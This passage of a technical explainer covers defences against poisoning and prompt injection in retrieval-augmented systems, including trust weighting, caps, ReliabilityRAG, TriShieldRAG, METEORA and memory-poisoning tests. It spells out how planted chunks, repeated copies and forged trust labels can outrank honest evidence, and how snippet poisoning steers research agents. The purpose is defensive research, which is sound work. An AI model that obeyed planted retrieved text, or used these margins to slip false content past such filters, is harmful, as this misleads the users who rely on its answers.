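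An optional step in the system would weaken the defence. For each of a document's three nearest neighbours, it multiplies the neighbour's similarity by its source value, then adds one-tenth of the total to the document's own source value. This never lowers a value, and it raises it most when the neighbours are highly trusted. A planted user post surrounded by peer-reviewed papers, each with a similarity of 0.8, would rise from 0.40 to 0.40 + 0.1 × 3 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.63. The peer-reviewed papers could gain at most 0.05, because the system caps values at 1. The authors found that the step had only a marginal effect on their collection, but a builder should leave it out because it raises the source value of text that imitates trusted documents.

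### A published sum: TriShieldRAG

Mohanty and colleagues use a weighted sum in which relevance counts least:

score = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance is 1.0 for sources on a list of approved publishers, 0.5 for unknown sources and 0.1 for documents tagged as planted. Consistency is the share of a chunk's words that also appear in the other retrieved chunks. The system drops any chunk that scores below 0.35 and ranks the rest.

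The paper gives relevance a small weight because attackers write their text to maximise it. At equal consistency, an approved source always outranks an unknown one, because the unknown source would need a relevance lead of 0.45 × 0.5/0.20 = 1.125, and relevance is scored from 0 to 1.

The TriShieldRAG paper also proves that the system never drops a chunk correctly labelled as coming from an approved source, because such a chunk scores at least 0.45 even with zero consistency and zero relevance. This protects good sources from the system's own mistakes, as long as the labels are right and no attacker can forge them. The guarantee is safe here partly because all five chunks were already selected by relevance. With a larger pool, it would also stop F, the page on bin collections, from falling below the threshold.

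For unknown sources, the threshold does little. Such a chunk starts with 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 and needs another 0.125. With no consistency at all, relevance supplies this once it reaches

0.125 / 0.20 = 0.625

A planted chunk written to match the query should manage that easily. A consistency of 0.36 (0.125/0.35) is also enough by itself. In the paper's tests without planted text, average consistency was between 0.52 and 0.66 on three question sets, so an average unplanted chunk of unknown origin passes even with zero relevance. With a consistency of 0.52, even a chunk tagged as planted would pass once its relevance reached about 0.61.

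Attackers can also exploit the consistency term. Unknown sources have equal provenance scores, and consistency has nearly twice the weight of relevance. Several planted chunks that make the same claim share many words, so each one raises the others' consistency scores. Once they dominate the shared vocabulary, the consistency term ranks them above the legitimate chunks.

In the authors' tests, the honest passages matched no entry on the approved list and got a trust score of 0.5, while the planted ones carried a tag that gave them 0.1. This gave every honest passage an advantage of 0.18 in the combined score. The authors acknowledge that using the tag assumes the system can already recognise planted documents, which is the problem it is meant to solve. When an attacker changed only the format of the planted text, the whole system did little or no better than no defence.

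### Setting the weights from the lead an attacker can reach

Karunanidhi reports that he chose Aegis's default trust weight by intuition, and the weights in both published rules are also based mainly on judgement. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* sets each score's weight by how well that score retrieves alone. This method doesn't work for trust scores, which can't retrieve anything alone because they are the same for every query. The margin formula is a better starting point, since the operator can measure how large a margin the collection needs.

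The operator starts with a sample of real questions, perhaps 200, whose answers each appear in a trusted chunk. In a private copy of the collection, testers add false passages that closely match each question. They then run the live system's retriever and relevance model, with the same fixed scale. For each question, they calculate the planted passages' lead by subtracting the relevance score of the highest-scoring trusted answer from that of the highest-scoring planted passage. A reasonable target, L, is the lead exceeded on only one question in twenty.

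The next choice is which trust gap to defend. For the city's web pages against a forum, the gap is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Leaving safety to the gate, the weights must satisfy

w_t × trust gap / w_r > L

If L is 0.20, the trust weight has to be more than a third of the relevance weight. A relevance weight of 0.75 and a trust weight of 0.25 are exactly at that limit. Weights of 0.70 and 0.30 meet the requirement and give a margin of 0.26.

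The margin also has an upper limit. When an honest forum post is the only good answer, it should still rank above trusted pages that don't answer the question. The testers collect such questions and measure how far the forum answer leads the highest-scoring irrelevant page from a trusted source. In the six-chunk example, C leads F by 0.27, so a margin of 0.26 keeps C ahead.

Sometimes no weights meet both requirements. The city needs a trust weight of at least 0.19/0.4 = 0.475 times the relevance weight to put the internal FAQ above the planted claim, but at most 0.27/0.6 = 0.45 times to keep the honest forum post above the bin-collection page. The operator then has to decide which error is worse or limit the number of low-trust chunks in some other way.

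If several weights are acceptable, the operator can choose among them by measuring answer quality on ordinary questions. Bruch and colleagues found that a handful of labelled queries was enough to tune the balance between keyword and embedding scores. Measuring L takes more queries, because L depends on the rare questions where an attacker does best. In a sample of 200 questions, only ten are in the top 5% for attacker success.

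The measured lead is a minimum, since a determined attacker will write better passages than the testers did. A fixed scale also sets a maximum. No chunk can score above 1, so no rival can lead the official page, which scores 0.78, by more than 0.22. A margin of 0.26 therefore keeps that page ahead of any single forum post, however well written. A trusted answer with a relevance score of 0.5 could trail a rival by as much as 0.5, and a margin that large would let in many irrelevant pages.

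The operator can reduce the attacker's possible lead in relevance by improving its own text. If the city's page lists the Saturday hours only in a long table, adding a short sentence that answers the question directly will raise the page's relevance score and make it easier to find. These measurements apply to one relevance model and one collection, so the operator has to repeat them after changing either.

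## Choosing the final set of chunks from the ranked list

Suppose the waste firm opens five forum accounts and posts from each that Mill Road has closed for good. A reranker that scores chunks one at a time can let all five posts into the context, where they look like five residents confirming the closure. Separate scores also can't show whether an answer has independent support. The city's web page and its internal FAQ might agree only because an employee copied one into the other, in which case the context contains the same evidence twice.

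Both problems concern the set of chunks as a whole, so the system has to deal with them after scoring, when it decides which chunks from the ranked list go into the context.

### A fixed number or a minimum score

The usual rule is to take the top three or five chunks. This keeps the length of the prompt predictable, but it selects the same number of chunks even when only one answers the question. A score threshold instead selects every chunk that scores above a set value. In the six-chunk example, with a safety gate and weights of 0.75 for relevance and 0.25 for trust, the official page (A) scores 0.81, the planted claim (D) 0.77, the FAQ (B) 0.73, the honest forum post (C) 0.69 and the page on bin collections (F) 0.64. A threshold of 0.65 excludes F, which taking the top five would have included.

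Neither rule limits the number of planted chunks. Five copies of D would all pass the threshold, and two of them would take second and third place in a context of three chunks. A builder can still combine the two rules to cap the size of the context and leave places empty when few chunks qualify.

### Caps and per-source limits

A cap limits how many low-trust chunks the context may contain. It is an option when no trust weight can both keep planted text low in the ranking and let honest forum posts through. Suppose the city excludes chunks with a safety score below 0.5, ranks the rest by relevance alone, and allows one chunk with a trust score below 0.5 in a context of three. The safety threshold removes the planted instruction (E). D is the most relevant chunk left and takes the one low-trust place. C ranks next but would exceed the cap, so the final context is D, A, B.

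Without the cap, the context would have been D, C, A. With only one planted chunk, the cap removed an honest post, C, and kept the false claim, D. The cap works better when the attacker plants more chunks. Five copies of D would fill all three places under relevance ranking, but with the cap the context is still D, A, B.

Mohanty and colleagues propose a similar quota on sources as future work but have not tested it. In a related experiment, they varied the number of planted chunks in five-chunk contexts for 100 questions from Natural Questions. The system gave the attacker's answer to 13% of questions with one planted chunk and 99% with five. A cap of one chunk in five could therefore prevent most of the damage, provided that honest chunks fill the other four places. This is a rough estimate from a single run with two of TriShieldRAG's defences active.

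If the pool has too few trusted chunks, the system should leave places empty rather than relax the cap. Relaxing it would remove the protection on subjects that only forums cover, where an attacker faces the least competition. With the cap in place, the model gets one forum post on those subjects instead of several. The cap also depends on correct labels, because a planted comment that inherits the city's trust score doesn't count towards it.

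A per-source limit allows, for example, two chunks from any one publisher or author. It stops a single account from filling the context, but five accounts count as five sources unless the operator has grouped them. A cap on low-trust chunks counts them all together, whoever wrote them. Per-source limits can also exclude useful text from good sources. If the staff manual's asbestos procedure runs over four chunks, a limit of two leaves out half of it, so the city might apply the limit only to outside sources.

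### ReliabilityRAG: the largest consistent set

Caps and limits never compare what the chunks claim. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, a peer-reviewed paper from the NeurIPS conference, select documents by looking for contradictions between them. The method has five steps:

1. A language model answers the question once per document, using only that document. The system drops any document that yields "I don't know".
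2. A language-inference model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other.
3. The system builds a contradiction graph, with a node for each document and a line between two documents if that probability is at least 0.5.
4. It finds the largest set of documents with no line between any two of them. If several sets tie, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
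5. The language model reads the selected documents together and writes the final answer.

Five chunks pass the city's safety gate, ranked A, D, B, C, F. F drops out because it has no information about Mill Road. If A, B and C all give the site's closing time as four, D contradicts each of them, and the largest consistent set is A, B and C. This set excludes the false claim and includes the honest forum post, which no rule that scores chunks separately could achieve.

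With three copies of D, each side has three chunks, and the ranking breaks the tie. A, B and C win because A ranks first. If the city had ranked by relevance alone, D would rank first and the planted set would win. Four copies of D win under either ranking. A cap applied before the consistency check prevents this, because only one low-trust chunk enters the check and A and B outnumber it, though the cap may exclude C.

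### What the proof covers

Shen and colleagues prove that with a perfect contradiction checker, the method selects exactly the honest documents as long as they are the majority. The honest documents agree with each other, so they form a consistent set. Any consistent set containing a planted document must leave out every honest one, so it contains only planted documents and is smaller than the honest set.

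A second theorem covers a checker that sometimes makes mistakes. It assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the checker's mistakes are independent and rare. Under these assumptions, the chance of selecting a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With 16 honest documents and 4 planted ones, one choice of the proof's constants allows the checker to report false contradictions in 1.6% of pairs of honest documents and to miss contradictions in about 25% of pairs with one honest and one planted document. The checker used in the experiments scores about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one, so it may not meet the 1.6% limit.

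Simulations suggest that the method tolerates more errors than the theorem allows. When 5% of pairs of honest documents were wrongly marked as contradictory and 20% or 40% of real contradictions were missed, planted documents rarely entered the largest set until they made up about three of ten documents or seven of twenty.

Other assumptions matter more for a builder. Honest documents have to agree, but two outdated city pages would outvote one current page. A document must also have the same effect alone as it has beside others, so planted text that looked harmless alone would escape the check. Finally, honest documents must be a majority of those that answer the question, not just of the whole pool. For RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, an average of only 26% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word. An attacker could outnumber those two or three documents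 in a pool of ten by planting four.

### Results on clean and attacked questions

Shen and colleagues retrieved ten Google Search results per question and replaced one with a planted document. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o-mini's answers that GPT-4o judged correct. RobustRAG is an earlier defence that also answers from each document separately but then combines keywords from the answers.

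| Questions and method | Clean | Injection in first place | Injection in last place | False claim in first place | False claim in last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| RealtimeQA, no defence | 77 | 49 | 64 | 45 | 55 |
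| RealtimeQA, RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 67 | 68 |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 70 | 76 |

ReliabilityRAG lowers accuracy on clean questions by at most one point here and recovers most of the accuracy that the attacks remove. In the undefended rows, one false document in ten lowered accuracy on RealtimeQA from 77% to 45%, so a cap alone isn't enough. These planted documents repeated their text ten times, which makes them stronger attacks than an ordinary forum post.

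Other researchers, Li and Chen, ran a harder test in which false documents filled 43 to 62% of the context. A version of ReliabilityRAG that built its final answer from keywords still gave 8 to 18 percentage points more correct answers than ordinary retrieval. ReliabilityRAG can therefore help outside the range that the proof covers, although TrustPropRAG, which also had simulated feedback on 30% of the documents, did better.

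Most of the added time goes to generating a separate answer for each document. On one data-centre GPU, the median time per question with Mistral 7B rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. Checking for contradictions took only 0.03 seconds, and searching for the largest set took less than 0.001 seconds.

### Sampling from larger pools

The search for the largest consistent set tests every possible subset of the documents. There are about a million subsets for 20 documents, and the number doubles with each extra document. For 50 documents, Shen and colleagues therefore sample 20 contexts of two documents each, favouring higher-ranked documents. The model answers from each context, and the system looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. The sampling can also weight documents by a reliability score, so a builder could use the source trust score, t.

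If planted documents hold 10% of the total weight, a context of two documents has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of containing none of them. With 20 such contexts, the probability that at least half contain no planted documents is about 98%. The contradiction checker's mistakes lower this probability.

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, the first-ranked document had about 10% of the weight. But with Mistral 7B, a document containing an injection planted in that position reached the final selection on 61% of RealtimeQA questions. A likely reason is that many benign documents didn't answer the question, so the planted one counted for more. The rate was 12% when the planted document ranked 25th and under 1% when it ranked 50th.

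The protection therefore depends on keeping planted text out of the top positions. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have made those positions hard to reach through two decades of fighting manipulation. But in their experiments, they reordered the search results with a relevance reranker and put the planted document at a chosen rank instead of letting it compete for one. An operator without a search engine's defences should order the pool by a score that includes source trust, because text written to match the query can easily rank first on relevance.

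Shen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to avoid the contradiction check. When the planted document was ranked first, the attack raised the share of questions on which it was selected from 61% to 72%, but accuracy didn't fall, because the evasive text was less persuasive. They tested only one adaptive strategy and call for tests of more.

### METEORA: selection by stated reasons

A contradiction graph can show a reviewer which chunks disagreed, but not why the system selected a chunk. *Ranking Free RAG* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed ICML paper, presents METEORA, which selects chunks using written reasons. A language model reads the question and writes each reason as a description of evidence that would answer it. For Mill Road, it might write "a passage stating the site's closing time on Saturdays". The system then selects the chunk most similar to each reason.

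The method also averages the vectors of all the reasons, ranks the chunks by similarity to that average, and cuts the list at the first unusually large drop in similarity. With similarities of 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.60 and 0.58, it would keep three chunks. The number of chunks varies with the question, but this step still ranks by similarity, despite the paper's title. An attacker who can guess the question can probably also guess the reasons.

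A verifier model then reads each selected chunk along with the reasons and the summaries of chunks it has already accepted. It removes a chunk if it is more than 90% confident that the chunk is false, contradicts accepted evidence or fails the criteria in the reasons. The order of checking could matter because if the verifier accepted the false claim about Mill Road first, the city's own page would appear to contradict the accepted evidence.

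On six sets of legal, financial and academic questions, METEORA found 93% of the relevant evidence on average, against 82% for the best reranker given the same number of chunks. It was much weaker at detecting planted chunks, with F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.51, although a filter for unusual wording scored only 0.06 to 0.15.

Most flags were for failing the criteria in the reasons, and less than 2% were for contradictions. This pattern more likely reflects what the verifier detects than what attackers do, because Saxena and colleagues had planted false facts. They infer instead that attackers mainly try to change how the system works. METEORA is useful where people must audit the selection, since four annotators who applied its written instructions to 100 examples classified 86% correctly. ReliabilityRAG has better evidence as a defence, though the two papers use different attacks and measures.

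### When agreement misleads

TriShieldRAG rewards chunks whose words also appear in the other retrieved chunks. Mohanty and colleagues first reasoned that this would favour honest chunks until more than half of the context was planted. When they measured it, planted chunks began to score higher at a share of 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS-MARCO.

The prediction failed because it was based on the number of chunks, but the score depends on how many words they share. Planted chunks that support one claim repeat much of the same vocabulary, whereas honest passages on a subject often discuss different parts of it. On Natural Questions, two planted chunks out of five are therefore enough to appear more consistent than the three honest ones. MS-MARCO's passages are short web extracts full of stock phrases, so honest chunks share more words and more planted chunks are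 needed to appear more consistent than them.

Mohanty and colleagues tried to predict the boundary from the average overlap within each group. Their formula implied a value below 0.214 for MS-MARCO, but they measured 0.558 and rejected the formula. Operators who use word overlap therefore have to measure the boundary on their own collections. On Natural Questions, a cap of one place in five is just below the boundary, but one place in three exceeds it. A fast but inaccurate search index raises the effective share of planted chunks because it misses some chunks that were not planted. At the least thorough setting Mohanty and colleagues tested, one planted chunk in five had an effective share of about 0.26.

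ReliabilityRAG avoids this error because it compares answers instead of vocabulary. But checking whether several models agree does not avoid it. TriShieldRAG's last step gives the same context to three models from different companies, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2, and accepts an answer if two of them agree. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

| Planted chunks among five | Attack success | Average agreement |
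|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most often in the cases where their answers were almost always wrong. They come from different companies, but they were all given the same planted text, so their errors were not independent. Agreement therefore measured how consistent the context was. When the models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted third of the context and tried again. With no planted chunks, this removed a legitimate chunk on 11 of the 100 questions, because the models had phrased the same fact differently.

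### Separate answers

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that separating the evidence protects better than using different models. RobustRAG separates it by generating an answer from each chunk alone, then aggregating the answers by counting keywords or combining the model's next-word probabilities. A planted chunk can then corrupt only its own answer. If the answers from A, B and C are four o'clock and the answer from D is that the site has closed, the count is three to one, however persuasive D is. An injection that gets past the safety gate also controls only one answer, whereas in a shared context it could control the whole response. This is why RobustRAG can guarantee a result for a limited number of corrupted chunks.

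Answering from each chunk separately doesn't help when most of the chunks are planted, since five planted chunks still produce five false answers. It also loses information, because neither chunk can fully answer a question that needs one fact from each, and keywords are a poor basis for longer text. For biographies written by GPT-4o-mini without an attack, Shen and colleagues report a quality score of 61 out of 100 for RobustRAG, 80 for ReliabilityRAG and 81 for no defence. ReliabilityRAG keeps the detail by letting the model read the selected chunks together, but a planted chunk that gets selected can then influence the whole answer.

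### When too little remains

Strict selection sometimes leaves one weak chunk or none. The system can then decline to answer (abstain) or search more widely. According to Shen and colleagues, an earlier system called CRAG does this with a model that predicts whether the question can be answered from the retrieved documents.

The rule should depend on how much harm an error could do. For opening hours, one current page from the city is enough. For advice on handling asbestos, the city might require two trusted sources, neither copied from the other. If only a forum post remains, the assistant could report it as unconfirmed and give the site's phone number.

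The assistant should abstain over a disagreement between chunks only if trusted sources are on both sides. If it abstained whenever chunks disagreed, the waste firm could use one false post to stop it from answering. Shen and colleagues suggest that when several highly ranked consistent sets exist, the system could summarise each view or ask the user to clarify the question, but they have not tested this.

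### Showing trust to the model

The last option is to tell the answering model how much to trust each chunk. Li and Chen put each document's trust score in the prompt and instruct the model to rely more on documents with higher scores. They tested this separately from reranking, on MS MARCO with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 28% |
| Labels without estimated trust scores | 27% |
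| Labels with estimated trust scores, no reranking | 35% |
| Reranking with estimated trust scores, no labels | 41% |
| Reranking and labels | 46% |

Labels helped only when the scores behind them were informative, and they helped less than reranking. The two work well together because reranking leaves some false documents in the context. In the city's context of D, A and B, for example, a label could mark D as coming from an unverified forum account.

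The system should write these labels itself, outside the chunk's text, and remove any imitation labels from the chunk. Otherwise an attacker could label a planted post as an official notice. Labels are a weak defence against prompt injection, because they work only if the model follows the operator's instruction over the planted one.

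## What trust weighting costs in answer quality

Trust weighting demotes a chunk based on its source, so it demotes honest chunks from low-trust sources along with planted ones. A system can lose correct text this way, such as the forum post about Mill Road's new hours. In his tests of Aegis, Karunanidhi measured how much answer quality a trust weight preserves during an attack and how much it sacrifices when the answer itself comes from a low-trust source.

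### Three false memories for each question

The test uses LongMemEval, a benchmark that places the answer to each question within a long history of conversations between a user and an assistant. Karunanidhi stored every exchange as its own memory, roughly 250 per question, and kept each question's history separate. Aegis fetched fifteen memories for each question. Claude Sonnet 5 then answered, with instructions to use only those memories and to decline if they didn't contain the answer.

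The planted text consisted of the 360 false exchanges that Aegis's screening had failed to stop, three for each of 120 questions. They made up about 1.2% of the collection, and each reused the wording of its question. Karunanidhi stored them as untrusted, as if they had come from a web page, and stored the genuine exchanges as internal.

| Collection and trust weight | Accuracy | Planted share of the context | Questions with a planted memory in first place |
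|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted text, no trust weight | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Planted text, shipped weight (0.15) | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Planted text, raised weight (0.35) | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

Without a defence, the planted memories took three of the fifteen places. The system kept 35% of its clean accuracy (30.0/85.0), a ratio called utility retained. Karunanidhi prefers this ratio to the attack success rate because the model adopted the false answer for only some of the questions it no longer answered correctly. The attack success rate would be zero even for a useless system that declined every question.

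The shipped weight recovered two questions out of 120, which could easily be chance (p = 0.80). The raised weight recovered 21 and brought retained utility to 56%, but the system still got 45 fewer questions right than on the clean collection.

### Why one weight failed and the other half worked

The margin explains most of this. At the shipped weights it was only 0.175, so the planted memories, which led the genuine evidence by 0.32 in similarity, usually stayed ahead. Internal memories score 0.7 higher on trust than untrusted ones, so the raised weights of 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity give a margin of 0.35 × 0.7/0.45 = 0.544, which is larger than the planted memories' lead.

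A planted memory can rank below the evidence and still enter the context, though. To keep it out, fifteen trusted memories have to outrank it, and the fifteenth is usually a much weaker match than the evidence. Suppose the evidence has a similarity of 0.60, the planted memory 0.92 and the fifteenth-best trusted memory 0.30. At a margin of 0.544, the planted memory ranks below the evidence, but it still enters the context because its similarity is 0.62 higher than the fifteenth memory's, which is more than the margin. This probably explains why planted memories hardly ever ranked first at the raised weight but still took more than one place in fifteen.

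### When honest text has low trust too

In those runs every untrusted memory was false, so the trust score identified the planted text perfectly. Karunanidhi built two more collections in which untrusted memories were not always false. In the first, he marked about a fifth of the irrelevant memories as untrusted and then planted the same false statements, so about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless. In the second, he marked the memories that contained the answers as untrusted and planted no false statements.

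| Collection | Trust weight | Accuracy | Questions with evidence retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, irrelevant text is untrusted; false text planted | None | 31.7% | 99.2% |
| Same | 0.35 | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Answers are untrusted; nothing planted | None | 85.8% | 99.2% |
| Same | 0.35 | 4.2% | 0% |

The first collection is a best case, because every honest memory that the trust weight removed was useless. Karunanidhi therefore treats 70.0% as an upper limit and attributes part of the gain to the loss of distracting text. That loss is unlikely to fully explain a result 22.5 points above the original collection's at the same weight. Harmless untrusted memories had filled only 6.6% of the context, about one place in fifteen. On questions that span several conversations, increasing the context from fifteen memories to thirty lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points, so removing one memory should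 matter much less. The amount of planted text left in this context might account for the rest, but Karunanidhi doesn't report it.

In the second collection, correct answers fell from 103 to 5. Memories containing the answers had filled about half of the context, and the trust weight replaced all of them with trusted memories that didn't help. The system mostly failed by not answering, with explicit abstentions making up 96.2% of its responses in this run. Some of the five correct answers may also be abstentions, since LongMemEval tests whether a system declines when it should.

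Few real collections get all their answers from untrusted channels. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a system with 10% of its evidence in such channels would lose about 10% of its answerable questions. He also points out that the weight lets attackers remove an honest source's content from the answers by getting the source labelled as untrusted. A cautious engineer who mislabels a source can cause the same loss.

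At the raised weight, accuracy rose by 17.5 points on attacked questions in the original collection and fell by 81.7 points on questions that only low-trust text can answer. Judged by accuracy alone, the raised weight is worthwhile only if attacked questions are at least roughly 4.7 times as common as questions of the second kind. With the more favourable gain of 38.3 points, the threshold is about 2.1 times. A city assistant that relies on forums for many local details probably gets too few attacks to reach even the lower ratio.

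Neither collection contained both planted text and genuine answers from untrusted sources, although a forum under attack would. In such a forum, the trust penalty would be the same for both, so the planted text would keep its lead of 0.32. The raised weight removed all the untrusted evidence but not all the planted text, so the model might receive a false memory with nothing to contradict it. It would then give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have abstained.

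### Is there really no usable weight?

Karunanidhi concludes that an additive trust term has no usable weight in the range of similarities he measured. He argues that any weight strong enough to resist an attacker who can shape the text also excludes all untrusted text. Whether he is right depends on what the weight has to achieve.

If it has to keep planted text out of the context, he is right, and no measurement is needed. Any weight that excludes a planted chunk also excludes an honest chunk that has the same trust score but matches the query less closely, as with the planted claim and the honest forum post about Mill Road. Changing the embedding model makes no difference unless it stops the attacker from writing text that matches better than the honest chunk.

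A trust weight is easier to find if it only has to rank trusted answers above planted ones. As with the city's weights, the margin it gives trusted chunks must be larger than the planted chunk's lead over the trusted answer, but smaller than an honest low-trust answer's lead over the weakest trusted chunk that would otherwise enter the context.

The planted chunk's measured lead is 0.32. Assume honest answers have a similarity of 0.60. If the weakest trusted chunk in the context has a similarity of 0.20, a low-trust answer leads it by 0.40, and a margin of 0.35 meets both conditions. If the weakest chunk has a similarity of 0.35, the answer's lead falls to 0.25, below the planted chunk's 0.32, and no margin works. The claim therefore depends on how much higher answers score in similarity than the rest of the collection.

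Karunanidhi tried only two weights and didn't report that spread, but in his results untrusted evidence never led by enough to overcome a margin of 0.544. Nobody has tested margins between 0.32 and 0.544, such as the 0.35 or 0.42 that a similarity weight of 0.50 gives with trust weights of 0.25 or 0.30. He argues that the gap between his two weights isn't worth tuning, because once any internal memory has a similarity above about 0.5, an untrusted one would need a similarity above 1.0 to rank. But that only stops it from outranking that one memory, and it could still take another of the fifteen places in the context. Some planted text did still get in at the raised weight, so exclusion was not automatic.

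He also used a single embedding model. The preprint doesn't name it, and the project page for Quantify Labs' *Aegis Memory* shows only that the embeddings come from OpenAI. Other models may separate answers from background text more clearly, and a cross-encoder might do much better. Suppose it scored honest answers at 0.95 and background text at 0.10. A planted chunk could outscore the trusted answer by at most 0.05, because the scale ends at 1, while honest answers would outscore background text by 0.85. Any margin between those two values would meet both conditions.

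To refute the claim, someone would have to find one setting that clearly improves accuracy when trusted answers are under attack and lowers it only slightly when the answers are untrusted. They would need to test both kinds of collection with several relevance models and a range of weights. Karunanidhi lists other embedding models as future work.

Such a setting might still disappoint in a large context, because the model would read the planted text along with the answer. At the raised weight, planted memories came first for only 2% of questions, yet accuracy was 37.5 points below the clean score. The claim is therefore probably close to true in practice for a context of fifteen, but it is much less certain for a context of three with a relevance model that separates answers well.

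Karunanidhi proposes capping untrusted text instead, but hasn't tested this. To make a difference here, the cap would have had to allow fewer than three of the fifteen places, because the planted memories took exactly three. A cap of one place would have limited planted text to 6.7% of the context, less than remained after the trust weight was raised, and still left a place that a legitimate untrusted memory could fill.

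A minimum trust score can also be too strict or too lenient. In one experiment in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the trust check rejected every candidate memory, including legitimate ones, and left the agent with an empty store. In another, it accepted 54 planted entries with perfect trust scores.

### How much web research depends on community pages

The loss in answer quality from trust weighting depends on how much useful evidence comes from low-trust sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* for research agents, programs that run many web searches on a question and write a report with citations. The Cornell Tech preprint covers 176 questions on eleven topics, including restaurants, dating apps, cryptocurrency and how to cancel a subscription.

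Pages written by users, mostly on Reddit, made up 16.7 to 23.4% of what three open-source agents retrieved. The study chose topics where community advice is useful and manipulation could be profitable, so these shares would be too high as estimates for web questions in general. Among commercial products, Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from such pages and OpenAI's tool took 0.4%.

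The same few pages kept appearing for related questions. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds about 13 words recommending an invented product to the search snippet of one such page. They changed the text only after the agent had retrieved it, so nothing false went onto the live web. The invented product appeared in 22 to 37% of all reports, and in 38 to 51% of the reports for which the agent had retrieved the altered page. In the preprint's abstract, they call the second range a citation rate, but in the results they report it as the share of reports that mention the product. With three altered pages, the product appeared in 33 to 46% of all reports.

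Search Engine Journal reported in June 2026 that none of the three kinds of defence examined stopped the attack without making the results worse, but there is little evidence for this.

The first defence drops community pages. Zhang and colleagues tried it on one agent, Co-STORM, by blocking eight sites. This removes the altered pages, but Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. Quality fell only slightly: a language model's rating of the reports went from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how varied the sources were went from 0.604 to 0.585. Zhang and colleagues argue that the real loss is larger, because the ratings mostly reflect how well the model writes and the variety measure misses what is distinctive about personal accounts. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show it.

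The second defence is to screen the retrieved text. Zhang and colleagues calculated that using a language model to check community pages would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, and that checking every page would add 33 to 61%, but they didn't test how well the model would detect the planted words. They did test a filter that needs less computation, which looks for text that a language model rates as improbable. The planted text was more fluent than the honest posts, so the filter would discard honest posts first. Of all their tests, this gives the clearest evidence that a defence would make results worse.

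The third defence checks the finished report. The attack changed only a sentence or two, so an attacked report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. The check therefore misses the attack, which is a different problem from lowering answer quality.

Dropping community pages probably lowers answer quality far more on some topics than on others. One agent, STORM, found 48 community pages that recurred across questions about cancelling Comcast's internet service and 24 for dating apps, but only one for weight-loss supplements. Other customers' experience is often the best evidence of how hard a subscription is to cancel, whereas official health sites probably supply most of the results on weight loss, as the authors suggest.

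### A vetted collection compared with the open web

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar trade-off with no attacker involved. The Icelandic study tested a public service that answers questions about the European Union. The service answered 287 generated questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once by searching the web. Five social science students with relevant backgrounds judged 449 of the answers.

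| Reviewers' judgement | Vetted collection | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answer had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Factually accurate, if it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with small edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

Using the vetted collection instead of web search lost nearly half of the answers. Of 179 questions that reviewers checked in both versions, web search answered 82 that the vetted collection didn't, while the vetted collection answered only 8 that web search didn't. The remaining answers were more often good enough to publish, but the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The figures for flagged sources aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag vetted articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant.

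Much of the loss comes from the age of this collection. Its articles date from 2011 to 2013, so it couldn't cover how the debate had changed by 2026. An operator with a current collection would lose less. As with Aegis, most failures were missing answers rather than false ones. In 87% of the cases where the vetted version failed to answer, it stated that it didn't have enough information.

Einarsson and colleagues also tried the milder approach of listing trusted sites in the web-search prompt and asking the model to prefer them. This raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. Because the request changed so little, it reduced coverage only slightly.

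### The honest evidence that trust weighting loses

Both studies lost large amounts of evidence. In an ordinary collection, the losses are mainly in a few kinds of text, which an operator can look for.

Trust weighting puts new sources at a disadvantage because they have no record. If residents set up a website to track changes to local services, it starts at the default trust score however careful the residents are. A strong trust weight then keeps its pages out of the answers, where they could have earned the site a better score.

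First-hand reports usually come from people with no standing as sources. A resident might write, "The gate was locked when I got there at half past four." This is good evidence about Mill Road's hours, but it comes from an unknown account and shares few words with the question or the official pages.

TriShieldRAG, by Mohanty and colleagues, can drop such a report and keep planted text. A chunk from an unknown source starts with a combined score of 0.225 and needs 0.35 to stay. Suppose the resident's report has a relevance of 0.40 and shares 10% of its words with the other chunks. Its score is 0.225 + 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.34, so the system drops it. A planted notice from another unknown source, with the same overlap but a relevance of 0.70, scores 0.40 and stays.

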